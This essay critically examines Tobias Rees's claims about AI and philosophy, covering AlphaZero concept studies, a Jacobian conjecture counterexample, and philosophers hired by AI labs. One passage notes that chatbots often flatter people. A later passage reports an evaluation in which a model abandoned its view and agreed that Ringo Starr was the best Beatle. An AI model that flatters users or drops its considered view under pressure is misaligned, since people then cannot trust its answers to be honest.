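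Text in the prompt also complicates Rees's claim that trained models "cannot revise the things they have learned". Ordinary use leaves a model's internal numbers unchanged, which is why Claude could miss the news about the Jacobian conjecture. But GPT-3 could already pick up a new task from a few examples in its prompt, and the systems of 2026 can search the web and keep notes between sessions, so they can take in a correction without any change to those numbers. This is often shallower than human revision, since a note may correct one fact without changing other beliefs that depended on it.

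### AlphaZero and the grandmasters

AlphaZero is Rees's best evidence that AI opens new spaces of thought. It learned chess by playing against itself, without using any human games. Rees says its moves came from "outside of history", and that its mental map of chess is "mostly outside" the human one.

"Mostly" is too strong, because McGrath and colleagues found many human chess concepts in AlphaZero's network, including ones about king safety and the value of the pieces. AlphaZero had rediscovered much of what people know. Some evidence does support Rees. As AlphaZero got stronger, its network first came to match a conventional chess program's measure of threats and then drifted away from it. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (2025), Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues studied a different model that plays at grandmaster level. Its early layers encoded human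 concepts with up to 85 per cent accuracy, but this fell to 50–65 per cent in deeper layers. The deeper layers may contain ideas foreign to humans, or they may just be turning familiar ideas into a choice of move.

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, looked for the foreign ideas directly. AlphaZero combines its network with a search through possible continuations. For a given position, they compared the line of play it preferred with a worse one it had considered. They then looked for a direction *v* in latent space along which the preferred line always scored at least as high:

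*v* · *z*⁺ ≥ *v* · *z*⁻ at every step,

where *z*⁺ and *z*⁻ are the network's internal states in the better and worse lines. Among the directions that satisfied this, they chose one that used as few dimensions as possible, and treated it as a candidate concept.

Schut and colleagues then trained an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero on examples of each concept, and kept the concept only if the training helped that version do better on new examples. They also required that patterns from AlphaZero's games reconstruct the concept better than patterns from human games.

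Finally, they gave puzzles based on these concepts to four grandmasters, all current or former world champions. The players tried one set, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then tried new puzzles on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
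| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

The four players' combined score rose from 25 per cent to 47 per cent. They improved on eight of the thirteen concepts, stayed level on three and got worse on two. Schut and colleagues call this a proof of concept, since the sample is tiny and the players may just have learned to look for stranger moves. All four saw AlphaZero's solutions, so there was no control group to rule that out.

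In one puzzle, the grandmaster developed a bishop in the natural way. AlphaZero first used the bishop to provoke a pawn move that weakened Black's king, then retreated it to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The weakness later made it worth giving up the queen for a bishop and a knight. Provoking a weakness and sacrificing a queen are both familiar ideas, but the best players in the world had not been combining them like this.

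This supports Rees's claim that AI can show people something new, and suggests that the new ideas are close enough to the old ones for an expert to start learning them from a few examples. The study can't show whether AlphaZero has ideas no human could grasp, because it was designed to find teachable ones and discarded 97.6 per cent of the candidates at the teaching stage alone.

### A result people could have found

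The Jacobian conjecture is a better test, because the AI's result is a complete piece of mathematics that people can inspect. The conjecture is about polynomial maps, which take a list of complex numbers to another list of the same length. It said that if such a map never merges nearby points, it never merges distant ones either. Fable's map in three dimensions satisfies this condition but sends three different points to the same place. The two-dimensional case is still open.

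Terence Tao (2026), in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample*, notes that checking the map takes only a brief calculation. Finding it by brute force looks hopeless, because about 1,300 coefficients have to cancel and there are far fewer numbers to adjust. But the idea behind it is quite simple. Multiplying a linear polynomial by a quadratic one gives a cubic. A typical cubic has three linear factors, and any of them could have been the original linear polynomial, so three different starting pairs give the same cubic. Tao then shows how to cut this multiplication map down to three dimensions. He can verify one of the steps by calculation but can't fully explain geometrically why it works.

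Mathematicians had missed the counterexample for decades, then understood most of it within days. Its main ingredient, multiplying simple polynomials, was already familiar.

AI has clearly found things people had not. Rees makes a stronger claim, that it can show us aspects of reality we are "simply not capable of discovering on our own". Neither chess nor the Jacobian conjecture establishes this, since a person could have found the moves or the map with more time or luck. Even a clear case of something beyond unaided human ability wouldn't show that AI is between human and machine. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved the four-colour theorem, that four colours are enough for any map, by having a computer check well over a thousand cases. No mathematician could realistically have checked them by hand, but the program was the kind of closed, rule-following system that Rees calls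 a tool.

### Symbiosis, self-knowledge and a new Axial Age

Rees hopes AI will become part of how people think. He borrows the idea of symbiosis from the computer scientist Joseph Licklider, whose 1960 essay compares people and computers to a fig tree and the insect that pollinates it, neither of which can reproduce without the other. Rees adds that in a symbiosis nobody can say where one partner ends and the other begins, and he thinks this could become true of humans and AI.

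Fig trees and insects depend on each other completely but are still easy to tell apart. Rees also says he isn't describing human dependence on AI, although he has just defined symbiosis as dependence. The line between human and AI also remained in the Jacobian case. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026), in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, report that the announcement credited Akhil Mathew with prompting the question and Fable with work leading to the map. Rees seems to be describing a close and valuable collaboration more than a symbiosis.

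Rees also hopes for a more personal kind of AI, one that runs only on its user's own devices, so that no third party sees the data, and has access to all their messages, documents, photos and voice memos. It could point out patterns in how they think and behave, discuss whether those patterns hold them back, and help them change. Rees connects this to the ancient practice of working on oneself, which Greek philosophers called *meletē*. He says the AI would be free of "conversational narcissism", the habit of turning every conversation back to oneself. That may be true, but chatbots often flatter people, which is just as bad for self-knowledge.

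Gardels asks whether all this could begin a new Axial Age. The philosopher Karl Jaspers used that term for the period more than two thousand years ago that produced Confucianism, Buddhism, Greek philosophy and the Hebrew prophets. Rees thinks it could, if we are lucky, and compares AI to writing. He follows the classicist Bruno Snell, who found no general word for mind or soul in Homer, and later scholars who argued that writing made abstract thought and self-reflection possible.

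Those scholars' conclusion is disputed. In *The Psychology of Literacy* (1981), Sylvia Scribner and Michael Cole studied the Vai people of Liberia, some of whom read a local script they had learned outside school. This literacy improved particular skills but brought no general gain in abstract thinking. If the effects of writing depended on how people learned and used it, the same is probably true of AI.

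Otto Scharmer, a researcher on social change, expects AI to narrow thought. The Berggruen Institute's *Noema VII* (2026) sets Rees's hope for self-knowledge against Scharmer's warning of an "epistemic monoculture". Scharmer compares AI to industrial farming, which raises yields while exhausting the soil. He fears that a single, computational way of knowing will crowd out others and treat the world as "a set of objects". Rees, by contrast, praises AI for helping him turn himself into an "object of thought".

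Scharmer's comparison isn't evidence that thought is becoming more uniform, but AlphaZero doesn't refute him. AlphaZero avoided human habits because it learned without human games, whereas chatbots learn from human writing and from people's ratings of their answers. Fable shows that a model trained on human writing can still find something new. Even so, a model could help a few mathematicians make discoveries while millions of people use it to write very similar emails.

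### Who makes the meaning?

In October 2025 Rees lectured in Freiburg on AI and Europe. According to the University of Freiburg's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), he said that Europe lacks the data centres, chip factories, cheap energy and skilled people to compete in building AI. He saw an opportunity instead in Europe's long tradition of reflecting on meaning. Silicon Valley cares about function and profit, he argued, but AI is "meaningless per se", and Europe must create the spaces in which meaning arises.

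This sounds much like the division he attacked in 2022, in which humans give meaning to a world that has none of its own. He had criticized it again only months earlier, in the February interview. There he credited Cassirer with the idea that making meaning sets humans apart, and said that deep learning had broken with this "human-centric" concept. The appeal to Europe is also odd, since the Axial Age he had discussed with Gardels owed as much to China and India.

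The two positions are consistent if Rees used "meaning" in two senses. His 2022 dispute with Bender was about whether a machine's words mean anything. In Freiburg he may have been talking about significance, or why something matters to someone. A machine could use words well without anything mattering to it, which fits his remark that AI cannot be smart for him. He may also have meant that AI as a historical development has no built-in purpose, so people must decide what to make of it. The university's report supports this reading, since it describes Europe's chance as giving meaning to "the AI phenomenon" and says humans will fill the new spaces "in interaction with AI".

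On either reading, though, people still do something that AI doesn't. If only humans can make things matter, Rees has kept human exceptionalism and based it on significance instead of reason. He could avoid this by saying that things also matter to animals, since they have lives to live. But then he would be relying on the distinction between the living and the non-living, which is one of the distinctions he says AI has made obsolete.

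## AI companies as philosophical laboratories

Rees thinks the people doing most to change basic concepts are engineers who don't regard their work as philosophy. In his 2019 essay for Quartz, written while he was at Berggruen, he called AI labs and technology companies "our most potent philosophical laboratories". He argued that if engineers at Google or OpenAI succeed in building a system that learns, they also undo the assumption that only living things can learn, whether or not they care about it. In "Non-Human Words" Rees repeated the claim and said these changes happen "in an unplanned, almost accidental way" because philosophy isn't usually part of research and development.

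Rees concludes that philosophers and artists should work beside the engineers. A historian of ideas can show from written sources that an old concept has failed, but Rees told Schmidt Sciences that with AI "you cannot know the new unless you actually build it". He seems to reason that nobody could have worked out from the concept of a machine what GPT-3 would do. How future systems change our concepts will depend on which systems people choose to build. He thinks most labs choose too narrowly, because they build AI to automate work, as factories did.

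Rees also thinks it naive to regulate AI with inherited concepts. At a 2019 meeting, someone from the European Commission said that people shouldn't build systems humans can't fully understand and control. Rees answered that this wasn't so easy, and she said, "Then don't build them." Rees tells the story to illustrate the fear of change. But she had stated a clear policy in old concepts, and he replied only that it would be hard to follow. The philosopher Oisín Keohane points out in *From Dundee to Claude's constitution* (University of Dundee, 2026) that Anthropic refused that year to let the US government use Claude for mass domestic surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. People can argue about that refusal without a new idea of what a machine is. Rees is more convincing on questions such as who is responsible when a system does something none of its builders intended.

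### Different questions from ethics review

Rees wants someone to examine the concepts that go into a product, whereas ethics reviewers check whether the product respects a value people already hold, such as fairness or privacy. Jacob Browning, the philosopher in Rees's best-documented placement, went into the lab asking, "What would it mean to program a computer that cares?" His question leaves open what would count as caring. An ethics reviewer would more likely ask whether a program that seems to care will mislead lonely people, which assumes that the caring is fake.

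Philosophical R&D and AI ethics are easy to confuse. *AI, Bauhaus and the Case for Philosophical R&D* (Hankins, 2026) sympathetically restates Rees's proposal as a call for "AI ethics think tanks". The Berggruen Institute also mixed the two when it placed the anthropologist Francis McKay for three years with AI4ALL, a nonprofit that promotes diversity in AI. McKay told the institute that the initial interest there was "the ethics side". The two also overlap, since an ethics reviewer who asks what privacy means once a model can infer things nobody told it is already revising a concept.

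### What came of the placements

Rees began calling labs in spring 2018. By the time of the Quartz essay, he could list philosophy and art teams at Google, Facebook and the Montreal start-up Element AI, and in labs at MIT, Berkeley and Stanford. He also said he regularly talked with DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft. He gave no names or results. Some of the teams may have been very small, since Browning alone covered both MIT and New York University (NYU).

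Browning's NYU placement was in the lab of Yann LeCun, who was also chief scientist at Facebook AI Research. The Templeton World Charity Foundation's *Transformations of the Human* describes a grant of $226,667 for the fellowship from 2019 to 2022, under which he was to observe how engineers discussed caring, even if they rejected the idea as unfeasible. The project could therefore succeed without changing anything they built. But Berggruen had also announced that the programme would "feed its findings back into the production of AI", so it is fair to ask whether it did.

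Two more researchers worked beside engineers on the everyday robot project at X, Google's sister company for experimental technology, where Rees joined the advisory board. They asked whether a robot could learn through its body instead of abstractly. The Berggruen Institute's *Transformations of the Human (ToftH)*, a 2020 progress report, mentions this project along with a museum exhibition, a sound piece and salons for members of Congress, but no change to the robots. No account has turned up of the other placements changing a company's systems or products either. That is weak evidence that nothing changed, because companies rarely publish their reasons for altering a design. It may also be too late to find out, because ServiceNow bought Element AI in 2020 and Alphabet closed the robot project as a separate unit in 2023.

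One placement did lead to a joint publication, but it gives Rees little support. In August 2022, Browning, then a postdoc at NYU, and LeCun argued in *AI and the limits of language* that a system trained on words alone will never reach a human level of understanding. Their position is much closer to Bender and Koller's than to that of "Non-Human Words", which had appeared a few months earlier. Rees could reply that human understanding is the wrong standard for a non-human system. LeCun had long held that machines must learn from more than text, so the essay doesn't show that working with a philosopher changed his mind.

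As a separate organisation, ToftH combined placements and art with a school that taught philosophy, art and technology as a single practice, according to e-flux's *Transformations of the Human*. At limn, Rees has been able to build things himself. A video published with the 2025 Noema interview came from limn's own AI system, which tries to classify an ambiguous drawing and never settles on an answer. The system has a philosophical purpose, though it is closer to an artwork than to a product.

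Rees also used some of his AI2050 fellowship money for a podcast, "In The Wild". On it, he listens to AI researchers describe their work, compares it with the history of thought, and tells them what he finds philosophically new in it. This might change how a researcher thinks, but Rees admitted to Schmidt Sciences that "no one knows yet" how to merge philosophical research with AI development.

### A Bauhaus for AI

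Rees takes as his model the Bauhaus, the German school of art and design that the architect Walter Gropius founded in 1919. As Rees tells it, many German intellectuals distrusted industry, but Gropius saw that steel, glass and concrete marked a break with the nineteenth century and that artists had a duty to find forms for them. In 2019 Rees wanted a school that would train people to practise engineering as philosophy and art. GESDA describes the ToftH School as an attempt to build one. By 2025 he was calling for research labs that would combine conceptual research, AI engineering and product design.

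The actual history is more complicated but supports Rees's view better. In 1919 Gropius called on artists to return to the crafts, in a manifesto with a woodcut of a cathedral on its cover. The Bauhaus embraced industry only around 1923, after artists and craftsmen had taught side by side in its workshops for several years. Its members found their programme partly by making things, which is how Rees thinks people will find new concepts.

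AI is harder to get hold of than the steel tubing Marcel Breuer bent into chairs. Breuer could buy tubing without having any say in how the steelworks was run, but a small lab can't afford to train a leading AI model, so it has to work inside a company or adapt a model that someone else has trained. A concept is also harder to test than a chair, and Rees doesn't explain how to tell whether a philosophical lab has succeeded. One test would be whether people outside the lab adopt its concepts because the concepts let them do something they couldn't do before.

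### Did Shannon get there first?

Bunk's *Language Machinery*, an excerpt from an essay in the Hedgehog Review, finds the phrase "philosophical laboratories" misleading because AI engineers have no positive philosophical programme, such as an explicit new theory of language, and admit that they lack important answers about why LLMs work. Rees can accept this, since he says that engineers change concepts without meaning to. But in that case the engineers supply only a surprising object, and someone else has to say which concept it supports.

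Rees has drawn several philosophical conclusions from deep learning. In 2019 he took it to show a continuity between humans and machines. In 2022 he took it to show that language doesn't need a human speaker, and by 2024 that AI is neither human nor machine. The first and last conclusions are hard to reconcile. If the companies were producing the concepts, one would expect the conclusions to be more consistent, so much of the philosophy seems to be Rees's own.

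The essay also argues that we are living in the aftermath of an event that began in the 1940s, when the mathematician Claude Shannon showed that statistics can both describe and imitate language. Shannon could imitate it using only a book. He picked a word, opened the book at another page, read until he found the same word, and wrote down the word after it, then repeated the process with the new word. One result includes the phrase "the head and in frontal attack on an English writer". Shannon's method chose each word based only on the one before it, whereas an LLM can take thousands into account.

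Shannon's 1948 paper counts against Rees's claim that AI companies established a new concept of language, since it already contained the statistical part of that concept. It is less damaging to his date for the event. On his definition, an event requires existing concepts to fail, and nobody had to rethink what humans are because of the near-gibberish sample sentences in Shannon's paper. A machine that produces such sentences fits the old concept of a machine better than one that can discuss the paper with you.

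Shannon is a good example for Rees. He was studying how to send messages efficiently at Bell Labs, which belonged to the telephone company AT&T, when he gave "information" a technical sense that has nothing to do with what a message means. Researchers in biology and psychology soon adopted it. So an engineer at a company did change a basic concept while solving a practical problem, but he did it on purpose and without working alongside a philosopher.

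### Who needs whom?

In 2019 the philosophy news site Daily Nous reported on the Quartz essay in *Advocating for Tech Firms to Hire Philosophers*. One reader thought a better title would be "Why Philosophy needs tech companies to hire Philosophers!" Another, the chief operating officer of a medical AI start-up with 33 employees, couldn't see how philosophers or artists would improve its products and wanted evidence of measurable contributions to products and profits. A third reader, who had trained in philosophy and worked in health technology, replied that he could see software uses that his technical colleagues missed.

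Rees never promised higher profits. The executive also said that the company looked completely different from what its founders had envisioned two years earlier, the kind of unplanned change that interests Rees. But it was reasonable to ask for evidence, and the placements provide little. The joke about the title is also fair, and Rees might partly agree with it. He gave up an endowed chair in 2016 after deciding that the university was part of the problem, and most of the systems he wants to study belong to companies that can end his access whenever they like.

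Belshaw's advice to "follow the money" is therefore worth taking seriously. Besides the Google fellowship, he points to Rees's fellowship from Schmidt Sciences, which Google's former chief executive Eric Schmidt founded with his wife, Wendy. He also notes that Rees used to be an editor at Noema, the Berggruen magazine that published the 2025 interview. The interview's credit line mentions Google and Schmidt Sciences but not Rees's past work for Noema or Berggruen, even though Rees uses the interview to praise a Berggruen project as a rare exception to the neglect of philosophical work on AI. Rees also calls for "strategic investments" in philosophical research labs, and he runs one, limn, which needs funders even if it is a non-profit, as the LAS Art Foundation describes it.

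In 2019 Rees denied that his programme provided "philosophical and artistic means for corporate ends". He may well have meant it, but a company can benefit from research without corrupting anyone. O'Connor and Callender point out in *Time for Philosophy's COI Policies to Grow Up* (2026) that an industry can support the lines of research that suit it. They wrote an open letter asking philosophy journals to make authors disclose ties to industry, which about 170 people had signed by early July.

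Funding can affect which questions a philosopher raises and how much space a strong objection gets, even though, as Kumar (2026) notes in *Philosophy's Alignment Problem*, it can't make a sound argument unsound. Readers can check Rees's reasoning about Descartes for themselves, whereas readers of a drug trial can't see whether the researchers dropped inconvenient patients. Kumar adds that philosophers without industry money have incentives too, because journals publish criticism of AI much more readily than praise.

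Rees passes quickly over some awkward questions. In 2025 he raised the objection that companies build AI for very different motives from his, and answered that he was deliberately giving AI "philosophical and poetic dignity". He told Schmidt Sciences "I have no critique to offer" of labs that build AI to automate human work, though he then called it a mistake to treat AI only as a machine. He may just be more interested in concepts than in wages, but his funding is a good reason to consult other writers about AI's effect on wages.

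### The philosophers AI companies hired

By 2026 AI companies were hiring philosophers, though there is no sign that Rees's campaign was the cause. Daily Nous' *Philosophers Working in or with AI Firms & Organizations* (2026) lists Amanda Askell, Joe Carlsmith, Ben Levinstein and Jackson Kernion at Anthropic, and Iason Gabriel, Julia Haas and three others at Google DeepMind. In July Harvey Lederman announced that he was joining Anthropic "to work on alignment and character". Other philosophers do contract work. Samuel Elgin describes giving a model a moral dilemma, challenging the weak points in its argument, and reporting to the company on how well it reasoned.

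Most of this work is about how models should behave. Askell oversees the constitution, a 23,000-word document that Anthropic uses to train Claude. According to Humanists Australia's *Philosophy Matters*, which summarizes a New York Times feature, the first version borrowed principles from sources such as the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and Apple's terms of service. The current version is meant to give Claude a good character, so that it can handle situations no rule covers. At DeepMind, a philosopher runs "moral imagination" workshops to help engineers turn ethical concerns into concrete changes.

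So philosophers can affect products, which partly answers the start-up executive. But they do it mainly with values people already have, and Rees wanted to go beyond that. The constitution is even a bit of a problem for him, because Anthropic responded to a new kind of system by moving from a list of rules towards Aristotle's idea of virtue, which is far older than the modern concepts Rees thinks have failed. He could say that "character" means something new when a neural network has it, and that Anthropic is learning what it means by building. That's plausible, but it seems closer to extending an old concept than to breaking with one.

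Work on AI welfare is closer to what Rees asked for. Geoff Keeling does it at Google, and Robert Long runs Eleos AI, a nonprofit that studies whether AI systems could matter morally. They can't simply apply an existing standard, because people developed the usual ones for living things. When Anthropic asked Eleos to evaluate a Claude model, Long tested whether it would keep to a considered view by insisting that Ringo Starr was the best Beatle. The model came to agree and soon praised Ringo's drumming. A newer model, tested in 2026, did not change its answer. Long draws no conclusion about consciousness from this. Eleos takes no money from AI labs so that it can criticize them freely, whereas Rees wants philosophers inside the companies.

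Some critics call the hiring "ethics-washing", meaning that companies use philosophers to look responsible. The Week's *Why AI firms are turning to philosophers* describes a fear that philosophical research is becoming an "extension of the marketing function" of AI labs. Hiring philosophers suggests that a company cares about safety and that its models are advanced enough to deserve serious people's attention. The hiring alone doesn't show whether the charge is true. It would help to know whether a company has ever given something up because its philosophers advised it to. Anthropic's refusal over weapons and surveillance put it at odds with its own government, but that doesn't show that its philosophers influenced the decision.

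Rees's proposal is more open to this charge than the work on model behaviour. An ethicist can at least advise a company not to release a product. Rees tells engineers that they are at the centre of an event on the scale of the Renaissance, and he says they often love it. He calls what they feel "philosophical dignity" and insists that it isn't a trick. It probably isn't, but the company gives up nothing by offering it, and his proposal gives philosophers no power to stop or redirect a project.
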